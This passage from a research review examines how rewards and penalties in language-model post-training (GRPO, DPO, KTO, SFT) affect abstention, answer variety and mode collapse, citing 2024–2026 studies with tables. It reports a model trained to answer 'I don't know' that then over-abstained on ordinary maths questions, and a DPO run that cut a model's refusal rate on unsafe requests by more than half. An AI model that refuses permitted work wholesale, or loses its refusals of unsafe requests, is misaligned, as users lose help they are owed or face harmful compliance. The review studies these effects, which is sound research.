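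A model can also learn to abstain too much without any penalty for wrong answers. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned one model to answer "I don't know" to the training questions it had always failed. It then abstained on 91% of school mathematics questions, which were not part of that training, and got 2% right, down from 83% before it. Training with their three-valued reward instead kept abstention on the same test under 3%.

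### When there is no safe reply

All these experiments used questions with checkable answers and gave the model an explicit way to abstain. Most of the models were small, although Wei and colleagues also reduced errors in a 70-billion-parameter model. None of the experiments measured whether the remaining answers became duller or more hedged, so they are evidence only about abstention, not prose or creativity. Wang and colleagues caution that abstention may work differently in creative writing, where right and wrong are less clear.

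One study does involve free text with no option to abstain, and its researchers argue that a harsher penalty made the text bolder. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints that help a larger one answer questions about images. A hint earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer, lost 1 point for making a right answer wrong, and lost half a point for leaving a wrong answer wrong.

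Hou and colleagues chose the smaller penalty because they believed a full-point penalty would encourage assertive hints. On hard questions almost every hint fails, and the few that succeed tend to be assertive. The model would learn to write assertively everywhere, including on questions the larger model already had right, and would spoil some of those answers. With a full-point penalty, correcting an answer scores 2 points more than failing to correct it, instead of 1.5, while spoiling an answer still loses 1 point.

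The argument is plausible but fits poorly with GRPO, the algorithm the researchers used. Only two rewards are possible for any one question, so standard GRPO again cancels the difference between losing half a point and losing a full one. If every hint in a group fails, none is reinforced or discouraged. The researchers chose a half-point penalty after a small set of trials, in which right answers turned wrong at similar rates under nearby penalties.

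## Do penalties narrow a model's answers, or do rewards?

Most of the training runs in the previous section gave credit for abstaining, but most training does not. In the best-known experiment without such credit, penalties preserved the variety of the model's answers and rewards reduced it. Research on DPO, however, found that penalties can narrow a model's output. Both findings can hold because a penalty's effect depends on how likely the penalized answer already was.

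### Learning only from successes or only from mistakes

Zhu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 competition math problems. Each model answered every problem eight times, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. Reward-only training reinforced the right answers and ignored the wrong ones, while penalty-only training discouraged the wrong answers and ignored the right ones.

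The researchers measured the results with pass@k. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B they sampled 256 answers to each problem. If c of n answers are right, the chance that a random k of them include a right one is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 answers out of 8 are right, a random 4 will include a right one with probability 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Averaging this over all the problems gives the score.

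A high k can reveal differences between models that score the same on a single attempt. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both score 50% on one attempt. With eight attempts per problem, the first model scores over 99% and the second still scores 50%.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three tests, in percent.

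| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100 |
| Reward-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalty-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

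With a single attempt, every method improved on the base model by a similar amount. With 256 attempts, penalty-only training matched or beat the base model on all three tests, while reward-only training did worse than the base model on all three. The reward-only model was already behind the base model at 4 attempts on MATH and at 8 on AMC23. On AIME 2025, the two were about equal from 16 to 128 attempts.

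AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and AMC23 only 40, so some of these gaps amount to only a few problems. At 256 attempts on AIME, the reward-only model solved 13 problems, the base model 14 and the penalty-only model 16. The loss of nearly six points on MATH, a larger test, is better evidence that rewards narrowed the model's range.

Qwen3-4B can write out long reasoning before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that option switched off. Penalty-only training raised its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets with reasoning switched on. GRPO did about as well, but reward-only training brought no improvement.

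The researchers also tracked the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, p:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain of the next token, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. Entropy stayed close to the base model's level throughout penalty-only training and fell fast under reward-only training. Under GRPO, it was between the two.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of useful variety because, as *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out, it cannot distinguish a model that finds many correct strategies from one that produces many different wrong answers. Pass@k partly makes up for this because only correct answers count towards it.

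These results are consistent with the collapse into "I don't know" in the previous section. Zhu and colleagues' scheme of +1 and −1 is equivalent to λ = 0, so the model has no safe alternative to attempting an answer, and a penalty on one attempt can only shift probability towards other attempts. Even the version that weighted errors ten times as heavily as successes offered no gain for declining to answer.

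### Other models and open-ended questions

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and confirmed only part of the result. Entropy again fell quickly under reward-only training and stayed high under penalty-only training, but performance depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Reward-only | Penalty-only |
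|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both signals | Improved, but less than with both signals |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Stopped reasoning and guessed the answer | Made no steady progress and drifted into gibberish |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |

The first row is the closest to a replication, since Zhu and colleagues used the same model. Even in that row, the penalty-only model matched standard training at 32 attempts but did not beat it. Zhu and colleagues had also seen performance decline when penalty-only training ran for hundreds of steps, and they suggested that some reward may be necessary for stability. All the models in both studies belong to the Qwen family or build on it, so other families might respond differently.

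Tang and colleagues also measured variety more directly, by counting the short word sequences in each answer that had never appeared earlier in training. Penalty-only training produced the most new sequences and reward-only training the fewest. Gibberish would also count as new, so this measure has the same weakness as entropy. Answers also grew longer under penalties and shorter under rewards.

Next they varied the balance between rewards and penalties on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, multiplying the updates from right or wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. The results depended mainly on the ratio between the two weights, and were best when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. They write that very heavy penalties made the model "overly cautious", by which they mean that it learned slowly. Heavier penalties raised entropy and lengthened answers. The researchers did not measure hedging.

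Most questions people ask an assistant lack the definite right answer that a math problem has. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison in *EAPO* on open-ended medical questions with Qwen3-8B. They scored each answer on its format, its similarity to a reference answer and the quality of its reasoning. Answers that scored at or above their group's average counted as good, and the rest counted as bad.

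Entropy again fell under reward-only training and stayed high under penalty-only training. When Zeng and colleagues gave rewards five times the weight of penalties, entropy collapsed almost completely and answers became shorter than at any other setting. They describe the output as increasingly conservative. If they are right, heavy rewards produced the effect that the hypothesis attributes to heavy penalties.

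The evidence on variety is indirect. Zeng and colleagues inferred it from entropy and from similarity to the reference answers, and did not compare a model's answers with one another. On a set of general medical questions, a language model acting as judge also rated the penalty-only model's answers worse, giving them 0.54 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the reward-only model's.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that penalties should have about five times the weight of rewards. Two separate series of runs on their urology questions supported that ratio. On the general questions, no ratio was clearly best. Penalty-only training was level with the best on one similarity measure, and a ratio of ten to one scored highest on the other. The run with penalties multiplied by five also fluctuated late in training.

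The best mixed runs in these studies weighted errors two, five or ten times as heavily as successes. Zhu and colleagues report results for only one mixed weighting, so their factor of ten was not chosen by comparing alternatives. Weighting penalties moderately more than rewards seems to help when the model cannot avoid penalties by abstaining, but the right ratio varies with the model and the task.

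### The squeezing effect

Research on DPO seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), builds on earlier work with Danica Sutherland and describes a "squeezing effect". When training pushes down an answer that the model was already unlikely to give, most of the freed probability goes to the answer it was already most likely to give, and nearly every other answer becomes less likely.

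The cause is how a language model turns scores into probabilities. The model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose training takes one step of size 1 to lower the log-probability of a token with probability p. The logit of that token falls by 1 − p. The logit of every other token rises by that token's own probability, so the logit of a token at 60% rises by 0.6 and the logit of a token at 1% rises by 0.01.

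The table shows the effect of one such step on four possible tokens, A to D, and compares it with steps of the same size in the rewarding direction.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Penalize A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.46 |
| Penalize D | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 1.15 |
| Reward A | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
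| Reward D | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.59 |

Penalizing A, the most likely answer, makes B equally likely, so the model's answers become more varied. Penalizing D, the least likely answer, makes them less varied because A gains eight percentage points. D had only one point to lose, so nearly all of that gain comes from B and C. Rewarding A also narrows the distribution, while rewarding D widens it.

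Tang and colleagues tested all four cases in training runs. They changed the weight on only the most likely or least likely fifth of the tokens, separately for right and wrong answers. Each time, entropy moved in the direction predicted in the table. Penalizing likely tokens raised entropy and penalizing unlikely ones lowered it, while rewards had the opposite effect.

In the same example, penalizing B, the second choice, raises A to 0.81 and lowers entropy to 0.93 bits, which narrows the answers more than penalizing D does. Only a penalty on the favourite, A, spreads the probability out in this example. If A is right, penalizing B does what the trainer wants, though it also reduces variety. If A is also wrong, penalizing B makes that mistake more likely until training samples A and penalizes it too.

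According to Ren, squeezing is stronger when the penalized answer is less likely and when the model already concentrates its probability on a few options, as pretrained models usually do. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, likewise links the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model can already tell are bad. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplified account of training and notes that several effects that account predicts also appear when developers tune real language models. Ren's experiments used models with at most three billion parameters.

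### Whose mistakes does training penalize?

The two lines of research penalize different kinds of answers. Zhu and colleagues penalized mistakes that the model had just made. A model samples its likely answers most often, so its frequent errors tend to be likely answers, like A. In the example, the model would produce A sixty times as often as D. If D were the only wrong answer, training would penalize it about once in a hundred samples, and squeezing would be slight.

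DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, which people or other models may have written. Rejected answers from these sources often contain wording that the model would hardly ever produce, so they resemble D. Training lowers their probability on every pass through the data, however rarely the model would have written them. The distinction is not absolute, because developers can also run DPO on pairs sampled from the model itself.

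The effect of a reward also depends on how likely the model already was to give the answer, which explains why two claims about rewards and penalties seem to contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues find that rewards sharpen a model's output and penalties spread it, while Ren writes that "positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite". Zhu and colleagues rewarded answers that the model already tended to give, as in the "Reward A" row. Ren was describing rewards for several acceptable answers from a dataset, each somewhat unlikely for the model, which is closer to "Reward D".

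The probabilities of the answers do not fully explain Zhu and colleagues' results. A model's probabilities for right and wrong answers add up to 100%, so raising the total for right answers by five points also lowers the total for wrong answers by five points. If training could take every possible answer into account, reward-only and penalty-only training would push the model in exactly the same direction. The difference between them must therefore come mainly from training on a few sampled answers at a time, along with technical details such as limits on the size of each update.

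When a model samples eight answers to a problem, reward-only training makes the correct ones more likely and all other answers less likely, including correct answers that were not sampled. The reinforced answers are then sampled and rewarded more often. This continues even on problems the model already solves every time. Penalty-only training stops updating on those problems because there are no mistakes to penalize.

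Penalty-only training has a corresponding weakness on problems the model never solves. Every sample is wrong, so each update makes the model less likely to repeat what it wrote but doesn't indicate a better answer. Tang and colleagues explain the gibberish from Qwen3-8B-Base similarly. They say repeated penalties shifted probability from likely tokens to others until irrelevant tokens began to appear.

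Ordinary language has some protection against this. If a wrong solution contains a word the model gave a 99% probability, such as the "of" in "the square root of", a step of size 1 lowers that word's logit by only 0.01. Zhu and colleagues argue that penalties can therefore correct mistakes without erasing grammar and basic knowledge. The protection weakens over a long training run, as these small reductions add up.

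### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO pairs each rejected answer with a chosen one, and rewarding the chosen answer can cancel the squeeze caused by penalizing the rejected one. If training rewards B and penalizes D equally, the small changes to all the other logits cancel out, and only the logits of B and D change. With steps of size 1, B's probability rises to 0.54 and A's falls from 0.60 to 0.40, so A, the favourite, gains nothing from the penalty on D.

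The cancellation is exact only where both answers continue the same text. Ren gives the example of a chosen answer that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". At the first word, both answers continue the same prompt. After that the texts differ, so the pushes apply to different contexts and squeezing can build up over the rest of the answer.

DPO also weakens its push on each pair of answers as training separates them, relative to the reference model, but it does so slowly. With β at 0.1, the push falls to half its initial strength only once the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown about 59,000-fold. For a rejected answer of 100 tokens, that could mean making each token about 10% less likely.

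Training can go wrong even without squeezing. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied what they call likelihood displacement, the side effect of DPO mentioned earlier, in which the chosen answer loses probability along with the rejected one. It is harmful only if the answers that gain probability differ substantially in meaning from the chosen one.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers used one prompt at a time. Each prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned the models to give the preferred word and then applied DPO.

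| Model | Training preference | Probability of the preferred word, before → lowest | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

In the first row, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" began to agree. Razin and colleagues trace this change to the way the network represents words. Each token has a vector, and its logit depends on how well that vector matches the network's internal state for the prompt. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state along the difference between their vectors. Whatever the two vectors share, including much of the words' negative meaning, cancels out, and the remainder can point towards "Yes". Simple squeezing can't be the cause, because both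 words follow the same prompt.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs of very similar answers caused most of the drop. If both answers in a pair are refusals, making one less likely can also make the other less likely, and compliance becomes more likely. Filtering out the most similar pairs prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to keep the preferred answers likely.

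This result matters for the hypothesis because the training made the model less cautious. A penalty reliably makes the rejected answer less likely, but where the lost probability goes depends on which answers were already likely and on how similar the preferred and rejected answers are. It can go to a bland answer if one was already likely, but it can also go to a reckless one.

### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

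In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that squeezing also limits reinforcement learning, including GRPO. They trained small Qwen mathematics models and gave them 128 attempts at each problem in five olympiad-level tests. The table shows the average of the five scores, given as a range where the researchers trained on different amounts of data.

| Model size | Pass@128 before GRPO | Pass@128 after GRPO |
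|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 40% | 36–37% |
| 7 billion parameters | 35% | 47–51% |

GRPO narrowed the range of problems that the smaller model could solve and widened it for the larger one. Huo and colleagues suggest that smaller models start with more concentrated distributions, which squeezing then concentrates further. The decline is small, however, at four to six problems out of 150, and on one of the five tests the smaller model improved in every run.

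A more direct measurement gives little support to their explanation. The researchers compared the model's solutions with one another and found that their average similarity barely changed, from 88.3 before GRPO to 88.2 after it. GRPO also combines rewards with penalties, and Zhu and colleagues showed that rewards alone could cause narrowing.

Their mathematical argument for squeezing also contains an error. They assume that training lowers one logit and leaves the rest unchanged, and conclude that nearly all other answers become less likely. Lowering one logit alone raises the probability of every other answer by the same proportion. In the four-token example, lowering D's logit alone by 0.99 would raise A's probability only from 0.60 to 0.604. Squeezing occurs because a training step also raises the other logits, and raises the favourite's most, as in Ren's account.

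Penalizing a model's own samples can still cause squeezing when a sampled answer contains unlikely tokens. Tang and colleagues showed this by putting extra weight on the penalties for unlikely tokens, which reduced entropy. In their runs and in Zhu and colleagues', the spreading effect of penalties on likely tokens seems to have outweighed the squeezing.

### Separate weights for good and bad examples

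KTO weights good and bad examples separately, so it might offer a way to test harsh penalties on ordinary text. A developer could make each bad example count five times as much as each good one. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists who showed that people feel losses more keenly than equal gains, but its default weights are equal.

The KTO researchers recommend choosing weights so that the number of good examples times their weight equals, or somewhat exceeds, the number of bad examples times theirs. With 1,000 examples of each kind, equal weights satisfy the rule. With 1,000 good examples and 10,000 bad ones, each good example should have at least ten times the weight of each bad one. The recommendation therefore leans slightly towards rewards, whereas the ratios that worked best in the reinforcement learning experiments leaned towards penalties.

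The rule changes how to interpret the earlier test, which removed up to 90% of the good examples. The researchers gave the remaining good examples more weight, which largely offset the imbalance and kept bad examples from dominating the training. The test shows that a model can learn from a small number of good examples if each counts heavily, but not what happens when penalties outweigh rewards.

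KTO also weakens the push against a bad example as the model becomes much less likely than the reference model to produce it. But because the comparison is with the reference model, an answer that was unlikely from the start is still pushed down strongly at first. Such an answer resembles D in the softmax example, and KTO's ratings often apply to text that the model did not write. A direct test would hold the data fixed, vary only the two weights, and compare the model's answers to the same open-ended prompts.

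## Where in training do models lose their variety?

Harsh penalties can explain why finished assistants sound alike only if the sameness appears at the training stages that use penalties. Researchers have argued about which stage is responsible since 2022, when the pseudonymous writer Janus described an OpenAI model that kept returning to the same few answers. Janus called this mode collapse and at first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI had tuned that model without reinforcement learning. In 2024 Mohammadi found the chat version of Llama 2 less varied than its base model, but comparing only those two models can't show which stage reduced the variety.

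Finding where a model loses variety requires saved copies from every stage of training, which few developers release. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released theirs. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 of these copies to measure how much variety each stage removed.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters, are a base model and 12 models trained from it. Three of the 12 belong to the Think line, which learns to write out its reasoning before answering, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The other six, called RL-Zero, skip SFT and DPO and go straight to reinforcement learning.

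The researchers gave the models 15 kinds of task, including mathematics, coding, news summaries, contested questions and stories. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. A separate program turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and the diversity score was the average distance between the vectors of two answers to the same prompt. For the Think models, the researchers compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

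| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On stories, the final Think model's answers were more similar to one another in content than the base model's, even though they used a much wider range of words and phrases.

Karouzos and colleagues link the difference between the two lines to their SFT data. SFT for the Think line used 2.3 million examples written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. SFT for the Instruct line used a broader collection that included answers from several GPT models, and it started from the Think model after SFT rather than the base model. Diversity therefore fell by 62 points during the Think SFT, and the Instruct SFT then restored 24 of them.

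So imitation reduced the model's variety with one set of examples and increased it with another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that SFT has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. Some models start out more varied than the text they are meant to imitate and others less, and fine-tuning can bring both closer to the text's level of variety.

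The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 53 points of diversity on news summaries and 63 on predicting the output of short programs, but only 2 on a set of everyday user requests. On school mathematics it added 21 points, and reinforcement learning then removed 37. This may be why earlier studies disagreed, with some attributing lost variety in reasoning to SFT and others attributing lost variety in stories to DPO. But Karouzos and colleagues did not vary the data while holding everything else fixed, so their explanation for the differences between the two training lines is plausible but unproven.

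### How much is left for penalties to explain?

The biggest single loss of variety in both lines came from SFT, which uses no penalties. In SFT the model only imitates example answers, and nothing marks any answer as bad. If two teachers tend to answer a question the same way, a model that imitates them well will too.

In the Instruct line, DPO and reinforcement learning together account for 28 of the 66 points lost, or about 42%. Both stages reward good answers and penalize bad ones, so the study can't show how much of the 28 points is due to penalties. In the Think line, the effects of the two stages cancelled out.

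The order of the stages affects these figures, because a stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages left. Karouzos and colleagues think DPO removed so little variety from the Think line because SFT had already removed most of it. If DPO had come first, it might have removed a larger share.

Olmo's teacher models include DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and GPT-4, which OpenAI tuned with human feedback. Some of the sameness that Olmo copied may therefore come from rewards and penalties in its teachers' training. The results limit how much penalties in Olmo's own training can explain, but they don't show where the teachers' sameness came from.

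The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity, but most of them also learned little. They got between 50% and 61% of school mathematics problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Training that barely changes a model will also preserve its variety, so their retained diversity is not strong evidence that reinforcement learning, penalties included, does little harm to variety. The type of reward mattered somewhat. The model trained on strict pass-or-fail coding tests kept 88% of its diversity, and the one trained to follow instructions kept 99%.

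### Losing errors and losing alternatives

Training is meant to remove some variety. If a model gives 16 different solutions to an equation that has only one, at least 15 of them are wrong.

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once across all answers and once across only the correct ones. If training removed only errors, the first score would fall and the second would stay the same. On geometry problems, the Instruct line's score fell from 0.198 to 0.101 for all answers and from 0.145 to 0.087 for correct answers. About 60% of the drop (0.058 out of 0.097) therefore remained when wrong answers were excluded.

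The researchers estimate this share at 57–64% for mathematics and 83% for instructions about format. On one coding test, the share was under 10%, so nearly all the lost variety there consisted of programs that didn't work. On another coding test, correct programs became much more alike in structure.

The comparison is imperfect because the two models solve different problems. The base model got 23% of its geometry answers right and the final Instruct model got 43%. A problem counted towards the second score only if a model solved it at least twice, so the Instruct model's score covers harder problems, whose solutions may naturally be more or less varied.

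When a model's answers lose variety, sampling many of them and taking the most common one helps less. On school mathematics, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model had less room to improve, but its 16 answers were also so similar that the extra samples added almost no information.

### Better stories, but fewer kinds of story

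Stories can't be marked right or wrong, so the researchers compared their variety with a judge's preferences. They expressed variety as the effective number of distinct stories out of 16, which is 1 if all the stories are the same and 16 if they have nothing in common. The judge, a language model called GPT-4.1-mini, compared each tuned model's stories with the base model's.

| Model | Distinct stories out of 16 | How often the judge preferred it to the base model |
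|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | – |
| Think, after SFT | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero models | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

In Olmo 3, most of the narrowing and most of the improvement had happened by the end of SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct stories by only another 0.3 to 0.6. The stages that use penalties therefore contributed little to the loss of variety in creative writing, where people complain most about blandness.

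The two columns, preference score and output diversity, measure different things. Someone who asks for one bedtime story cares about the quality of that story and would probably be better off with a tuned model. A teacher who reads 30 stories that pupils wrote with the same model will notice that they resemble one another, even if each is competent. A model with a high preference score can therefore still produce a set of stories that is tedious to read.

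The 97% figure is also weaker evidence of quality than it looks. Base models mostly just continue text, so they are easy to beat, and some of the base model's 6.9 kinds of story may have differed only in how they rambled. The judge might also have favoured the Instruct line for writing like its own, since that line imitated answers from GPT-4.1. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Think line learned from other teachers during SFT and won just as often.

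A similar trade-off appears in stories that people wrote with AI help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites Doshi and Hauser's 2024 finding that AI help could raise readers' ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike.

Two changes in how the models generated text made only a modest difference to variety. The researchers used the same moderate level of randomness for every model, which slightly understates the gap between the base model and the others. The base model produced 6.9 distinct stories at that level and 7.9 at the higher level its developers recommend. Stopping the Think model from reasoning before it wrote raised its diversity score on stories from 0.20 to 0.25, still less than half the base model's 0.54.

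### Repeated names and numbers

The repetition is easy to see in finished models. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four current models and five prompts. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of them. Gizmodo lists the words as lighthouse, keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian, conductor, Mara, Elias and Elara, and names GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite among the models.

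These words are uncommon in published literature and in pretraining data, but Hamilton and Mimno found them in preference data that all current models have probably used. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno also traced the pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its tuning data. A few thousand examples may be enough to give a model its stock characters. This looks more like copying than avoiding a penalty, since a lighthouse keeper is no safer a character than a bus driver.

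Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models and measured how often two randomly chosen characters shared a name. If a name appears c times among N characters, it contributes

c(c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

to that probability. Four Elaras among ten characters, with six other names used once each, would give 12/90, or 13%. The models averaged 7.3% with ordinary prompts. That is about as much repetition as if every author in a library chose names evenly from a list of 14.

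Telling the models to avoid the overused names made them repeat other names instead, and the share of names that appear in civil registers fell by more than half. A much better method was to have a model write the story with placeholders and propose several sets of names with a probability for each, then have a program pick one set at random. This cut the repetition by 89%, and keeping count of the names already used brought the total reduction to 95%.

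The same thing happens with numbers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It chose 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When they ruled out 42, it chose 37 52% of the time. Models from five other families also each favoured one number, though not always the same one.

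When GPT-4o was told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A on all 200 attempts. When asked in a single request how the answers should be distributed, it correctly gave 70% and 30%, so it had not lost the knowledge it needed.

Jang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, through its training. They gave it five target distributions and measured what share of its answers would have to change to match each one.

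| OLMo-2 stage | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

SFT caused about 41% of the deterioration on this measure, DPO 44% and reinforcement learning 15%. Penalties could therefore explain more of the deterioration here than in the Olmo 3 stories. But a version of Mistral whose developers describe only SFT showed the same gap, with an average distance of 0.45 compared with 0.20 for the base model. Further training on code, without instructions, did not make a Qwen model worse. Even the base models did poorly at this task and failed both targets with five unequal options.

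### Do raters prefer familiar text?

The loss of variety may also start with the people who rate answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters tend to favour text that feels familiar, a mild preference it calls typicality bias, and that training amplifies this preference.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. From it they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer that a base model considered more likely tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The researchers describe the reward as

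r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real value and α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Putting this reward into the formula for the best trained model gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

With no bias, γ is 1 and equally good answers keep their original proportions. Any bias makes γ larger than 1, which favours answers that were already common. If the bold and safe wedding toasts from earlier were instead equally good and started at 30% and 70%, an α of 0.57 and a β of 1 would reduce the bold toast's share to 21%. With β at 0.1, its share would fall to 0.3%, even though nothing in this example penalizes failed jokes.

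The real effect is probably smaller for long answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from likelihoods per token, but the formula uses the likelihood of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average familiarity of the wording, the bias on a 100-token toast is a hundredth as strong, and at β = 0.1 the bold share falls only to 29%. For one-word answers, the two calculations give the same result. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality, so some of the apparent preference for familiar wording may be a reasonable preference for clearer writing.

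Typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text, is a rival to harsh penalties as an explanation for lost variety. The two can look alike because only differences in reward count, so a bonus for familiar text is equivalent to a penalty for unfamiliar text. But the bias concerns what raters mark down, while the harsh-penalty hypothesis concerns the size of the penalty for an error. A developer could reduce that penalty without changing the bias.

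The bias doesn't easily account for Elias and the lighthouse, since it favours text to which the reference model already gives high probability, and those words are rare in pretraining data. SFT would have to make them common first. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) also reports that tuning does more than make models more certain of their existing choices. The study compared models with the choices of about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments, and tuned models predicted those choices worse than base models did. The tuned models' top choice also matched people's less often, whereas added certainty alone would have left that rate unchanged.

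Zhang and colleagues' remedy, called verbalized sampling, is to change the prompt. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each. The table compares this method with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a list of five answers without probabilities. The computed score runs from 0 to 100 and is an average over many models. The human ratings run from 1 for very similar pairs to 4 for very dissimilar ones, and cover one model per task.

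| Task and measure | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, computed | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, human | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, computed | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, human | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, computed | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, human | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that adding probabilities usually worked about as well as asking for all the answers at once, but sometimes worked worse. The people in this study judged only how different the texts were, while a language model scored their quality. On poems, it rated verbalized sampling about level with the other methods.

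The success of verbalized sampling suggests that tuning hides much of a model's variety without erasing it. Asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times and named only two states in all. With verbalized sampling, it named California five times and covered 20 states. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used after training can't fix the problem alone, but they tested removing the model's reasoning, not asking for several answers together.

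### A narrow target, even with equal rewards

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) offer a second rival explanation, which requires neither biased raters nor harsh penalties. They argue that the best solution to the usual training objective is a narrow distribution, so a model that learns it perfectly will lack variety.

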